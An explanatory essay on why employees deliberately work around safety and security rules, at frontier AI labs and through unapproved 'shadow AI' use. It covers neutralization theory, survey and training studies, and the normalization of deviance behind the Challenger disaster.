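# Why insiders circumvent AI safety rules and what makes compliance stick

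## What counts as working around an AI safety rule

People inside an organisation sometimes break its safety or security rules on purpose without wishing anyone harm. They want to save time or meet a deadline, or they think the rule does not fit their case. Psychologists and security researchers have studied this conduct for decades, first in industrial accidents and later in office computing. It now matters for artificial intelligence in two settings. At frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, staff may work around safety procedures. In many more workplaces, people use AI tools without their employer's approval or knowledge, a practice called shadow AI.

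Here is an invented example of each. An engineer at a lab is preparing a model for release on Thursday. A second team must review a late change to the model's safety filter, but has no time before Monday. The change is small and she has made many like it, so she ships it unreviewed. In the other case, a claims handler at an insurance firm has to summarise a ninety-page client file by five o'clock. Company policy bars client data from unapproved tools, and the approved tool cannot take a file that long. He pastes the file into a public chatbot and has a usable summary in a minute.

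Both are insiders, meaning people with authorised access to their organisation's systems and decisions, whether as employees, contractors or managers. What they did is called circumvention, which is not following a rule while knowing that it applies.

### Five explanations for one missing review

An auditor may later find that the engineer's change went out with no review on file. The missing record could have five different explanations, and what the lab should do depends on which one is true.

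An employee who goes ahead without a required review may have thought it had taken place. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a human error as an action or decision that the person did not intend, and a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. Clearer screens and better training help with errors. Threatening punishment helps much less, because people who believe they have complied see no reason to act differently.

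She may instead have skipped the review to meet Thursday's deadline, which would be a non-malicious violation. The psychologist James Reason, in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008), describes breaches of procedure as usually "deliberate but non-malevolent", meaning that people intend to break the rule but not to cause the bad outcome that occasionally follows. Reason took up the subject after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, in which operators shut down one safety system after another so that visiting engineers could repeat a test of another safety measure, a generator meant to keep the emergency cooling pumps running until the standby diesels started. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace*, similarly describe office computer users who often break security policy knowingly but mean no harm.

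If she instead wanted the change to escape notice because it opened a back door, that would be malicious abuse. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) identifies two main dangers from models that labs run in-house: misbehaviour by the AI itself and insider threats, in which employees or contractors with privileged access misuse or steal models. Some defences, such as requiring two people to approve a change, work against both hurried and hostile insiders. But deadlines and excuses explain little about why a spy would break the rules.

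If someone with the authority to waive the review did so beforehand, the engineer had an authorised exemption and broke no rule. A careful exemption replaces the check it removes with another. In October 2024, Anthropic outlined a scheme of this kind in the public log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments (Anthropic, 2026). The scheme was for outside partners whose work, such as safety testing, calls for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic would vet each partner's trustworthiness and purpose to compensate for the adjustment.

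An override is a decision to proceed despite a rule or a safety objection. Some overrides are within the rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A leader who rejects a recommendation to wait has overridden a safety objection without breaking a rule. But a launch manager who lacks that power and tells an engineer to skip a required review has both overridden the rule and circumvented it.

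Some real cases are hard to classify. In October 2024 Anthropic published a short list of instances in which it had fallen short of its own policy. In one, it finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The company explained that the delay had produced better evaluations, called the definition of the interval ambiguous, and extended the interval to six months. If the staff knew the date and let it pass, this was a non-malicious violation, though a trivial one. If they had read the interval differently, it was an error. The published account fits either explanation. The same conduct would comply with the new interval, so anyone judging a breach needs the text that was in force at the time. Finding the right version takes some care because the policy changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

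A person who violates a rule may not have done wrong. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform on 6 July 1988, the emergency procedure sent everyone to the galley area, which was in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who obeyed died. A group of divers disobeyed, went down to the bottom of the platform and got to a rescue boat. James Reason therefore sorts conduct by whether the rule was good, bad or missing, as well as by whether people followed it. Anyone who calls the engineer's shortcut a problem is assuming that the review was worth having.

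### The rules at stake

Labs publish a fair amount about their own safety requirements, and the law now backs some of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's documented safety protocol under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, OpenAI evaluates each covered model before deployment and holds it back if the remaining risk is too high. Skipping a test can therefore concern regulators as well as managers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also called for a checkpoint much earlier than release, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

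Other rules govern changes to code and systems. Anthropic's security plans of October 2024, many of which were already in operation, included mandatory review of production code and a security team's review of infrastructure changes. The engineer broke a rule of this kind.

Monitoring rules cover what staff must do when an alarm goes off. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that watches models during training and testing, and pages the safety, security and research teams if it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A team could circumvent this rule by letting the run continue past the deadline, or by declaring the alarm false without establishing that it was. Teams may be tempted to do so because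 interrupted runs are expensive, and the monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

The rules on information handling mostly protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logging. Anthropic also planned temporary access with the smallest possible permissions, a stated justification and a prompt on a hardware device. Each of these takes a researcher a few minutes and has to be repeated many times.

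Firms that merely use AI tend to have simpler rules. Staff may use only approved tools, must keep certain data out of them, and must disclose when AI has helped produce a piece of work. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with leaders at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services, shows what these rules protect against. An unapproved tool brings in an outside supplier that nobody has assessed. Pasted data leaves the firm by a route its controls do not cover. Undisclosed use leaves no record from which an investigator could reconstruct how a document was produced if something goes wrong. The claims handler broke the first two rules, and he will break the third if he signs the summary as his own work.

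Shadow AI and circumvention overlap but are not the same. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues name unclear employer guidance as one common driver of shadow AI and count AI features embedded in other software among the risks. An employee who clicks a "summarise" button newly added to an approved program may be using AI that the firm never assessed, without breaking any rule they know of.

### A simple model of the choice

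One inequality is enough to compare the remedies for circumvention. A person breaks a rule when

c > p·s + (1 − n)·m

On the left side, c is the time, effort and output a person loses by following the rule. On the right, p is the perceived chance of being caught and s is the penalty, so p·s is the punishment the person expects. How bad it feels to break a rule one accepts is m. An excuse can remove part of that feeling, and n, a number from 0 to 1, is the share it removes.

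Suppose, in made-up units, that the engineer loses 40 by waiting until Monday. She puts the chance of detection at 0.05 and the penalty at 200, and the breach carries a moral cost of 50. With no excuse (n = 0), the right side is 0.05 × 200 + 50 = 60, which exceeds 40, so she waits. Then she thinks that the change is too small to matter, which removes 60% of the moral cost. The right side falls to 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 30, and she ships, even though the penalty and the chance of detection are the same. With these numbers, any excuse that removes more than 40% of the moral cost would lead her to ship. Criminologists call an excuse of this kind, available before the act, a neutralization.

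Each remedy acts on a different term. Deterrence raises p or s. In the case where the engineer ships, doubling the perceived chance of detection to 0.1 raises the right side to 40, which is just enough to stop her. Usability lowers c, and cutting it from 40 to 30 would also stop her. Legitimacy, the belief that a rule and those who enforce it deserve to be obeyed, raises m, which would have to rise from 50 to 75 to have the same effect. It may also lower n, since people probably find it harder to excuse themselves from a rule they respect. The units are invented, so these figures can't be used to rank the remedies.

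The inequality simplifies what Reason calls the mental economics of violating, which includes more benefits and costs. The benefits he lists include excitement and looking macho, which a model of code review can probably omit. The costs include accidents, injuries and the disapproval of friends, which the inequality can count only as part of m. The inequality also leaves out timing. Reason observes that the benefits of a violation are immediate while the costs seem remote, so a penalty that comes a year later should be entered as a smaller s.

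Sometimes workers can't readily do their job without breaking a safety rule. British Rail's rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But some couplings were too short to join unless the buffers were squeezed at the moment of contact, so the only immediate way to couple those wagons was to stand between them. Shunters died doing this every year. James Reason calls such breaches necessary violations and attributes them to the workplace rather than the worker.

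A bigger difficulty is that the model only fits people who notice they are making a choice, and often they don't. According to Reason, many violations are part of skilled habit, like cutting across a park because the paved path is longer. They flourish where the organisation rarely punishes breaches or rewards compliance. Even a breach that the job once made necessary may persist because it turns out to be easier. By her fortieth unreviewed change, the engineer no longer weighs 40 against 30. She still knows the rule, which is why this remains circumvention and not error. When a whole team drifts this way because no disaster has followed, sociologists call it the normalization of deviance. The inequality probably best describes the first few breaches and the moments when a new penalty or a new colleague makes people look at their habits again.

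### How researchers measure violations

Violations are hard to count because the people who know most about them have reasons to keep quiet. Researchers use four main methods, and each misses something different.

Researchers can present a short scenario in which an employee under pressure breaks a rule, and ask readers how likely they would be to do the same. Readers don't have to admit to breaking any rules themselves, and the researcher can change one detail at a time, such as the penalty. But people may not do under a deadline what they said they would do when they had time to think. Stated expectations can also make a theory look better than it is. Reason reports a test on 182 operators of a North Sea platform in which four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in violating. That is unusually high for research on behaviour, but one of the four factors was the operators' own estimate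 of how likely they were to break rules, which is close to the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

Self-report, which asks people what they have done, can reveal practices that leave no other trace. In a survey of 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England, which Reason also reports, only 58% said they had the procedures open while doing a job, and 56% of operators and 51% of managers used unofficial notes known as "black books". But people forget, slant their answers or misjudge themselves, and they cannot report habits they no longer notice. Reason found that drivers who score high on questionnaires about their own violations do not regard themselves as worse than anybody else.

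System logs do not depend on anyone's candour, but they miss anything done outside a logged system, such as on the claims handler's phone. Even a well-equipped lab has had gaps. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. By November it covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That monitoring covers models, not staff, but a person's breach can go undetected because of the same kind of gap. Logs also reveal little about motive. An entry showing that no review took place is consistent with all five of the stories about the engineer.

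Incident reports can come from many sources, and OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. But the reports start from harm or a near miss, so they leave out every breach that led to neither, which is most of them. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard of widespread shadow AI but no major incident. In March 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and soon capsized. The ship's master had assumed the doors were shut because the practice on board was to report only problems, and nobody had reported one. A firm makes the same mistake when it treats an empty incident log as proof of compliance.

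Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied shadow AI through long interviews because they concluded that logs, surveys or incident data alone could not capture it. Interviews can reveal people's reasons, and one participant volunteered that they had used an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report. But most of the people interviewed were senior, and the researchers acknowledge that leaders see only part of what their staff do.

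## How employees excuse breaking a rule, and whether the excuses can be answered

The American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued in 1957 that juvenile delinquents often justify an offence to themselves before committing it, so the reasons people give an interviewer for breaking a rule aren't necessarily made up on the spot. Many delinquents felt guilty about what they had done and respected people who kept the law. Sykes and Matza therefore rejected the view of some contemporaries that delinquents lived in a subculture where theft or fighting counted as good conduct. If delinquents shared the values they violated, something had to stop those values from restraining them.

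Sykes and Matza explained delinquency by a set of excuses that they called techniques of neutralization. Few people treat a rule as binding on everyone at all times, and even criminal law accepts pleas such as self-defence. Delinquents stretch these exceptions further than a court would, so they can break a rule while still believing in it. Matza later called this temporary release from moral restraint "drift".

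The theory assumes that the person accepts the rule, since someone who sees no point in it has no guilt for the excuse to remove. It also assumes that the person has the excuse before breaking the rule, since an excuse invented afterwards could not have caused the breach. Both assumptions are more likely to hold for theft than for password rules, and much of the later dispute is about them.

### Seven excuses

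Sykes and Matza described five techniques. Criminologists have since added more, and two of the additions often appear in research on offices. The lab and office examples below are invented.

Someone using *denial of responsibility* blames circumstances or other people. Sykes and Matza wrote that such a person sees himself as a billiard ball, knocked helplessly from one situation into the next. An engineer at a lab might tell herself that the missing review is not her fault, because her manager chose the release date and the reviewers chose their hours. An office worker who pastes client data into a chatbot might think that no company can expect him to follow a forty-page policy.

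*Denial of injury* is the belief that nobody will get hurt. Car thieves, in Sykes and Matza's example, may say they are only borrowing the car. An engineer might think a three-line change to a safety filter can't do any harm, and an office worker might think a file is harmless to paste once he has deleted the client's name. This excuse is hard to answer because it usually turns out to be true, since most small changes work and most pasted files cause no visible trouble.

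In *denial of the victim*, the person admits that someone may suffer but thinks they deserve it. A researcher whose experiments the security team has held up for weeks might feel that the team deserves any trouble he causes by going around its access controls. An office worker might feel the same about a firm that blocked her favourite AI tool without consulting anyone who used it. This kind of excuse grows out of grievances. *High-Risk Deviant Decisions* (Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2018 study by Willison and colleagues, which found that unfair procedures were more strongly linked to intentions to abuse computers among people who accepted this excuse.

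*Condemnation of the condemners* shifts attention from the rule-breaker to whoever makes or enforces the rule. A lab employee might skip a safety test because the executives who now insist on it waived it for the last launch. An accountant might ignore a ban on unapproved AI tools because the people who wrote it have never done accounting. Deer poachers in a 1999 study by Eliason and Dodder claimed that the game wardens hunted illegally too. Security researchers also include in this category complaints that a policy is unreasonable or takes too long to follow, and those complaints may be fair.

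A person who makes an *appeal to higher loyalties* puts a duty to someone else above the rule. A paralegal might use a forbidden tool so that a colleague doesn't have to work all night. A team at an AI lab might skip a test because it believes that shipping late would let a less careful company set the standard for the industry. People who joined a lab to make AI safe can thus see that aim as a reason to break a safety rule.

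The *defence of necessity*, which the criminologist William Minor added in 1981, is the claim that the rule-breaker had no real choice. An on-call engineer might share an administrator password because the approval system is down and an expensive training run is about to fail. The claims handler could also use this excuse. Trinkle and colleagues cite a real example from hospitals. A patient's wristband called for a 10 mg dose, but the pharmacy had sent two 5 mg doses, so the barcodes did not match. The nurse could either file a time-consuming error report or bypass the check, give the right dose and move on to the next patient.

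The *metaphor of the ledger* is the excuse that a person's good conduct makes up for breaking a rule. It comes from Carl Klockars's 1970s study of a professional dealer in stolen goods. A researcher who has spent a year building safety evaluations might feel entitled to skip one. A salesman who has finished every compliance course on time might decide that pasting one contract into an AI tool won't count against him.

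### The Finnish survey

Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, brought this theory into the study of office security with a survey of employees in Finland. To find realistic violations, they first wrote to 111 security experts and managers at Finnish organisations, and 54 replied. The most common complaint was that people fail to lock or log out of their computers.

They then wrote three short scenarios. Pekka copies a customer database, including credit card numbers, to an unencrypted USB drive so he can work while travelling. Seija leaves her workstation logged in for others to use because her manager told her to. While away on business, Hannu gives a colleague his password so the colleague can get a file. In each case the character expects to save the company time. Respondents rated how likely they would be to do the same, and how far they agreed with statements expressing six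 of the seven excuses, all except denial of the victim.

The survey also asked about formal sanctions, informal sanctions such as losing colleagues' respect, and shame. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely each consequence was and how much of a problem it would be, and Siponen and Vance multiplied the two ratings. The published appendix contains the questions and the correlations.

| What respondents rated | An example of the questions, in paraphrase | Correlation with intention to violate |
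|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | A breach is all right if it gets the job done | 0.66 |
| Defence of necessity | A breach is all right under a tight deadline | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | My hard work makes up for an occasional breach | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | A breach is OK if it does no harm | 0.53 |
| Condemnation of the condemners | A breach is less wrong if the policy takes too much time | 0.45 |
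| Denial of responsibility | A breach is OK if you aren't sure what the policy is | 0.34 |
| Informal sanctions | Would your colleagues think less of you? | −0.30 |
| Formal sanctions | Would you get an official reprimand? | −0.28 |
| Shame | Would you be ashamed if colleagues knew? | −0.26 |

A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two measures have a perfect linear relation, and 0 means that they have none. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common. That share is 44% for the appeal to higher loyalties and 8% for formal sanctions.

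When Siponen and Vance put excuses and sanctions into one statistical model, neither formal nor informal sanctions had a significant effect any longer. A rough calculation with the published correlations shows how this can happen. People who expected formal punishment were also less inclined to agree with the excuses. The correlation between formal sanctions and the appeal to higher loyalties was −0.34. Holding agreement with that one excuse constant, the effect of formal sanctions shrinks from −0.28 to

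(−0.28 + 0.66 × 0.34) / (1 − 0.34²) ≈ −0.06

The same sum done the other way round leaves the effect of the excuse at 0.64, almost unchanged.

Punishment may still have an effect. People who expect it may be less likely to entertain excuses, in which case holding the excuses constant hides part of what punishment achieved. Siponen and Vance also dropped the one formal-sanctions question about the overall chance of punishment after a violation. The two they kept are about what would happen "if management learned" of the violation, so the measure leaves out how likely people are to be caught.

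The strongest result has a similar problem. The two items kept for higher loyalties are about whether breaking the policy is all right to get a job done, or if you get your work done. Neither mentions loyalty to anyone. The scenarios describe people doing the same thing, breaking a policy to get their work done. Someone who approves of this in general will naturally expect to do it in a particular case, so the correlation of 0.66 between the two answers reveals little about how people think. The six excuses also correlate with one another at between 0.50 and 0.77, which suggests that respondents were partly expressing one broad attitude, something like "work comes before policy".

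The denial-of-responsibility items have the opposite weakness. They describe people who are unsure of the policy, have not seen it advertised or don't understand it. Most of these people would be making a mistake rather than circumventing a rule, which may be why this excuse had the weakest link with intention.

### Other countries and harsher penalties

A larger study, Vance, Siponen and Straub's *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations* (2020), found a smaller role for excuses. It surveyed 615 employees of one multinational company across 48 countries. Each person read one of six randomly assigned scenarios, which the company's security manager had helped to write. The study's model added moral belief, meaning whether the respondent thought the character in the scenario had done wrong.

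Moral belief had by far the largest effect. A rise of one standard deviation in the belief that the act was wrong went with a fall of 0.47 standard deviations in the intention to do it, with the other factors held constant. On the same scale, excuses came second at 0.20 and shame third at −0.12. Formal sanctions (0.01) and informal sanctions (0.07) had no significant effect overall, although informal sanctions mattered to respondents who put the group before the individual. Adding excuses to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 13% to 22%, and adding moral belief raised it to 36%. Vance and colleagues note that a 2019 meta-analysis by Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot likewise ranked moral beliefs among the strongest predictors of compliance and sanctions among the weakest.

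Vance and colleagues found no sign that the effect of excuses depended on the cultural values they measured. This is decent evidence that the Finnish result was not specific to Finland, though all the respondents worked for one firm, and probably at most about a fifth of those who saw the invitation responded.

The study did not test the theory's most distinctive prediction. If excuses work by removing guilt, they should matter most to people who think the breach is wrong, and hardly at all to people who see nothing wrong with it. In the previous section's simple decision model, the excuse therefore scales down the guilt. Vance and colleagues instead estimated separate effects for excuses and guilt and added them together. They found that people who accept excuses are more willing to break rules, but this would also be expected if those people just cared less about the rules.

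Trinkle and colleagues asked whether excuses still work when the penalty could end a career. They recruited accounting students at an American university who had learned in class that they could lose their licence for altering an auditor's working papers. In the scenario, a supervisor tells a junior auditor to remove or play down weaknesses in a client's accounting system. The researchers randomly varied whether the auditor had one of five excuses in mind or none, and whether the auditor believed the chance of getting caught and the punishment were high or low. After exclusions, they had 304 responses from 104 students.

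The model's baseline was 3.13 on a scale from 1 (definitely would not alter the papers) to 5 (definitely would). A severe punishment with a low chance of getting caught lowered this by 0.54, a minimal punishment with a high chance lowered it by 0.41, and a severe punishment with a high chance lowered it by 1.06. Denial of responsibility, in which the auditor reasons that the decision isn't his because his supervisor gave the order, was the only excuse with a significant effect. It raised the score by 0.36, about a third of the reduction from a severe punishment with a high chance of getting caught. Defence of necessity had the next largest effect, an increase of 0.22, but this was not significant.

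Even for denial of responsibility, the evidence of an effect is weak. Trinkle and colleagues used a one-sided test, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five excuses. The effect was also significant only when they averaged two answers, one about what the student would do and one about what another auditor would do, and not for either answer alone. They may not have tested the appeal to higher loyalties properly. The statement meant to express it was that altering the report would be less bad than altering the financial figures, which compares two acts without appealing to loyalty.

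The auditors' study looks like a reversal of the Finnish one, because sanctions had a strong effect and excuses a weak one. Some of the difference surely comes from the stakes. Hiding weaknesses from an audit is close to fraud, while many people would forgive leaving a computer unlocked. The methods also differ. Siponen and Vance measured what people already believed about punishment in their own firm, while Trinkle and colleagues told readers what the character believed, which makes the threat vivid and leaves no doubt about it. AI engineers have no professional licence to lose. The tentative finding about supervisors may be more useful for them, since a launch manager's instruction can give a whole team an excuse.

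### Whether the excuse comes first

A survey taken on a single day can't show whether the excuse or the habit came first. People may expect to break the rule because they accept the excuse, or they may have shared passwords for years and adopted the excuse later to feel better about it. A clumsy policy may also have produced both the habit and the excuse.

Criminologists have argued over this for decades. According to Trinkle and colleagues, a 2005 review by Maruna and Copes concluded that neutralization helps explain whether people persist in crime or stop, but not why they start. A 2015 review by Copes and Deitzer was more favourable and found the theory widely accepted for particular kinds of deviance. The auditors' study helps somewhat because it assigned the excuses at random, so earlier habits could not have produced them, but it gives the theory weak support at best.

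For rules that people face every week, it matters less than it seems whether the excuse comes before or after the first breach. Suppose an engineer ships her first unreviewed change in a rush and only afterwards decides that it was too small to matter. She then already has that excuse when she considers the second change. Minor's 1984 description of neutralization as a "hardening process" fits this case. A lab that wants to prevent later breaches can reasonably target the excuse even if it played no part in the first.

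The assumption that people accept the rule they break is more doubtful. Vestman (2020), in *Kriittinen analyysi neutralisoimisteorian soveltamisesta tietojärjestelmätieteessä*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, argues that the earlier security studies never really applied Sykes and Matza's theory. They borrowed its list of excuses but neglected the assumptions that explain why anyone would need an excuse. Vestman's supervisor was Mikko Siponen, who had himself contributed to this research.

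Vestman interviewed 24 employees of two organisations in different industries, both heavily dependent on security. She sorted their explanations using the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman's 1968 distinction between justifications, in which people accept responsibility for an act but deny that it was wrong, and excuses, in which they admit that it was wrong but deny full responsibility. Sykes and Matza's theory is mostly about people talking themselves out of guilt, but Vestman's interviewees mainly gave excuses. For example, they had been in a hurry, or had not known or understood the instructions. They seldom had any say in the security tools they had to use, and they did not necessarily feel personally responsible for breaches.

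In Vestman's revised account, security has not become a social norm in these workplaces, meaning a standard that colleagues uphold by approving or disapproving of one another's conduct. Without such a norm, people feel little guilt about a breach and have little need to excuse it. She therefore recommends clear goals and instructions that staff can understand, find quickly and follow.

Her evidence is limited because she recruited interviewees through one another, so they may have shared a point of view. People explaining themselves to a researcher may well also prefer an apology to a defence, whatever they thought at the time. Still, her account fits the 48-country study rather well, since the strongest predictor there was whether people thought the breach was wrong at all. A claims handler who regards the data policy as the IT department's business may feel no guilt when he breaks it, and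 so need no excuse. But many people at an AI lab presumably do believe in testing models before release, so they would need an excuse to skip it. If so, the original theory may suit labs better than the offices where researchers have tested it, but none of these studies included lab staff.

Some interviewees in Vestman's thesis criticised how a person's position affected their security behaviour. Vestman suggests that people higher up may be more inclined to justify their breaches, but she leaves this as a question for further research. If she is right, a firm that teaches only junior staff to resist excuses leaves out the managers, who are more inclined to make them.

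All of these surveys measured intention rather than behaviour. Vance and colleagues defend this because the two are strongly correlated in general, and they see no reason why security should be different. But answering a questionnaire doesn't produce the temptation or guilt that, according to the theory, leads people to make excuses.

The students' answers in the auditors' study also give reason for doubt. They rated their own likelihood of altering the papers at 2.07 on average and another auditor's at 3.42. In 77% of responses, they rated the other auditor as more likely to do it. Either these students were unusually honest or they understated their own likelihood of doing it.

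Research on real violations is rare. *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research* (Siponen, Soliman and Vance, 2022) reviews 84 articles that apply deterrence theory to computer use. Only one was a field experiment on how punishment affected actual violations. The paper's main criticism is similar to Vestman's but concerns research on punishment. It argues that security scholars borrowed a theory from criminology and overlooked its basic assumptions.

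### Answering the excuses

If excuses do help people break rules, a firm could try to take the excuses away by arguing against them. Making people feel guiltier may not work, because people use the excuses to deal with guilt.

Barlow and colleagues tested whether short written messages can answer these excuses. *Don't Make Excuses!* (2013) used scenarios about password policies to compare messages about punishment with messages answering three excuses: denial of injury, the metaphor of the ledger and the defence of necessity. The two kinds of message worked about equally well. *Don't Even Think About It!* (2018) again found that brief statements addressing particular excuses reduced people's intention to break a policy. Both studies measured what readers said they would do in a hypothetical case, so neither shows that such messages change conduct at work or that their effect lasts.

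Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2020) made the most ambitious attempt to answer employees' excuses. In *Can Individuals’ Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*, they ran training sessions at a branch of a multinational energy company in the United Arab Emirates. Their interviews showed that employees built passwords from their own or their relatives' names and reused them across applications. Most knew that a password policy existed but could not recall what it required. The branch's IT staff had said that passwords were not a problem because the system rejected weak ones, but it often failed to recognise names in other languages.

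Of the 98 employees, 87 attended a 90-minute session led by one of the researchers. They all learned what makes a password strong, discussed their own password habits in small groups, and practised memory tricks for passwords that are hard to guess but easy to remember. Twenty-one people received only this training. The other 66 also learned how a weak password could harm them and the company, and heard arguments against eight excuses. Five of these were described above (all except denial of the victim and the metaphor of the ledger). The other three were entitlement ("I can choose any password I like"), relative acceptability ("other people's are worse") and defence by comparison ("at least I'm not lazy"). The trainer also presented the memory tricks as a reply to the excuse that strong passwords take too long.

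The design draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. In this theory, people find it unpleasant to hold beliefs that clash with each other or with their conduct, so they change a belief or their conduct to remove the clash. The trainer tried to create a clash between what employees did with their passwords and what they now knew about the risks, and to rule out the excuses that would have let them tolerate it.

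Participants filled in the same questionnaire just before and just after the session. Afterwards, those who had heard the counter-arguments agreed less with the five older excuses than the control group did. The type of session accounted for between 4% and 9% of the variation in these scores, after adjusting for earlier answers. The weakest of the five results, for denial of responsibility, is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. Agreement with the three newer excuses did not change significantly. The intention to use strong passwords rose, and the type of session accounted for about 10% of the variation, conventionally a medium-sized effect.

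This result is less impressive than it sounds. Employees chose whichever session fitted their schedule, so the groups were not random, although employees did not know which session was which and the groups had given similar answers beforehand. The trained group saw a demonstration of the dangers as well as hearing replies to the excuses, and either could have produced the change. The most serious problem is that a trainer spent much of an hour and a half explaining why certain excuses were unacceptable, and employees then rated how acceptable those excuses were before leaving the room. Even if the ratings were anonymous, anyone who had paid attention knew which answer was expected.

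Three weeks later, the researchers sent the trained group the questionnaire again. Only 20 people answered, less than a third of the group. Scores were still better than before the training, and Siponen and colleagues found no significant fading. But with so few replies, they could have missed substantial fading, and the employees who answered were probably the ones who took the training most seriously. The control group did not take part in the follow-up. Nobody inspected the passwords at any stage, so the training changed what people said about excuses and their passwords, but it is unclear whether it also changed what they did.

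The lesson had a good reply to the employees' excuses, which other attempts may lack. Employees said that strong passwords took too long to invent and were too hard to remember, and the trainer could show them a quick method on the spot. Some excuses at an AI lab have equally good replies. If a team wants to skip a test because a less careful company might get ahead, a colleague can point out that skipping it would make their own company less careful. If an engineer believes that small changes are harmless, her lab may be able to show her one that broke a filter, which would probably persuade her more than a general warning.

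Other excuses are correct. The claims handler says he has no choice, and as long as the approved tool can't take his file, he is nearly right. If a trainer argues with him, he will only conclude that the people who wrote the policy don't understand his job, which gives him another excuse. To answer him, the firm would have to provide a tool that takes the file or have a manager move the deadline. Before writing any training, a firm should therefore collect the excuses its staff use and work out which are true, because only the false ones should be answered with an argument.

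A lab could run a better experiment than any of these because it already records which code changes went out without a review. It could randomly assign whole teams to an ordinary security session or to one that answers their excuses, then count the unreviewed changes over the next six months. This would show whether the training changed what employees did, and for how long, without asking them what they intended.

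## How exceptions become normal practice under deadline pressure

People stop needing an excuse for skipping a review once it no longer feels wrong. If a team ships small changes unreviewed for a year and nothing breaks, its members may come to see this as normal. This can happen without anyone noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

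### The Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. NASA and its booster contractor, Morton Thiokol, already knew that gas was eroding the seals. This had happened on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023).

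Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, summarises how the engineers came to accept this. They had expected no damage to the seals. When the first damage appeared, they analysed it and decided the joint could tolerate it, because a second ring would hold if the first one failed. Vaughan considers this the critical decision. From then on, the engineers judged new damage against what earlier flights had survived rather than against the design.

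Each flight that survived worse damage led engineers to accept a wider range of damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, compares the engineers' past experience to an elastic waistband. NASA also lowered the joint's official rating from its most serious category to one for parts with a backup. In the month before Challenger's launch, it closed the problem out of its reporting system.

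The warnings were easy to explain away at the time, though they look obvious now. Engineers would trace damage to a cause as small as a piece of lint and correct it, and the next few flights would come back clean. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past the first ring and reached the second. The engineers suspected the cold, but they thought Florida was unlikely to have another such spell, so nobody hurried to collect temperature data. By the middle of that year, the seals were eroding on every flight. Even this was reassuring, because NASA's new procedure for seating the rings properly made erosion more likely, and the damage matched what the engineers had predicted.

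Challenger's launch was forecast to be the coldest yet. The evening before, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed by telephone whether the cold would affect the O-rings in the booster joints. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, which had also suffered the worst O-ring damage. But they had rushed to prepare their charts so that a decision could be made before fuelling began at half past midnight. The charts also included data suggesting that the O-rings would hold at 30°F, and a case of damage at 75°F.

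Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who ran the booster project, attacked the analysis. Engineers normally had to prove that a shuttle was safe to fly, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers now asked them to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers didn't have the data to do so, partly because nobody had hurried to collect it the year before.

Thiokol asked for a private discussion, in which four of its managers reversed its recommendation against launching. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked if anyone had more to say. Nobody spoke, so people at the other two sites didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The engineers didn't know that Marshall's top decision-maker had begun a list of people to call to cancel the launch.

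### Drift or cold calculation

The presidential commission that investigated the disaster left the public with the simpler impression that managers knew the launch was risky and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Scholars call such people amoral calculators, meaning that they break a safety rule when they expect to gain more than they lose by it.

Vaughan found that the records in the National Archives did not fit this story. The engineers who objected that night had repeatedly recommended launching with damaged seals. If managers had thought the morning launch might kill the crew, they could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was between 40 and 50°F. That was still below the engineers' limit, but waiting would have been an easy way to reduce the risk. The commission thought that managers had broken rules about passing information upwards, but Vaughan concluded that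 they had followed every rule for launch decisions.

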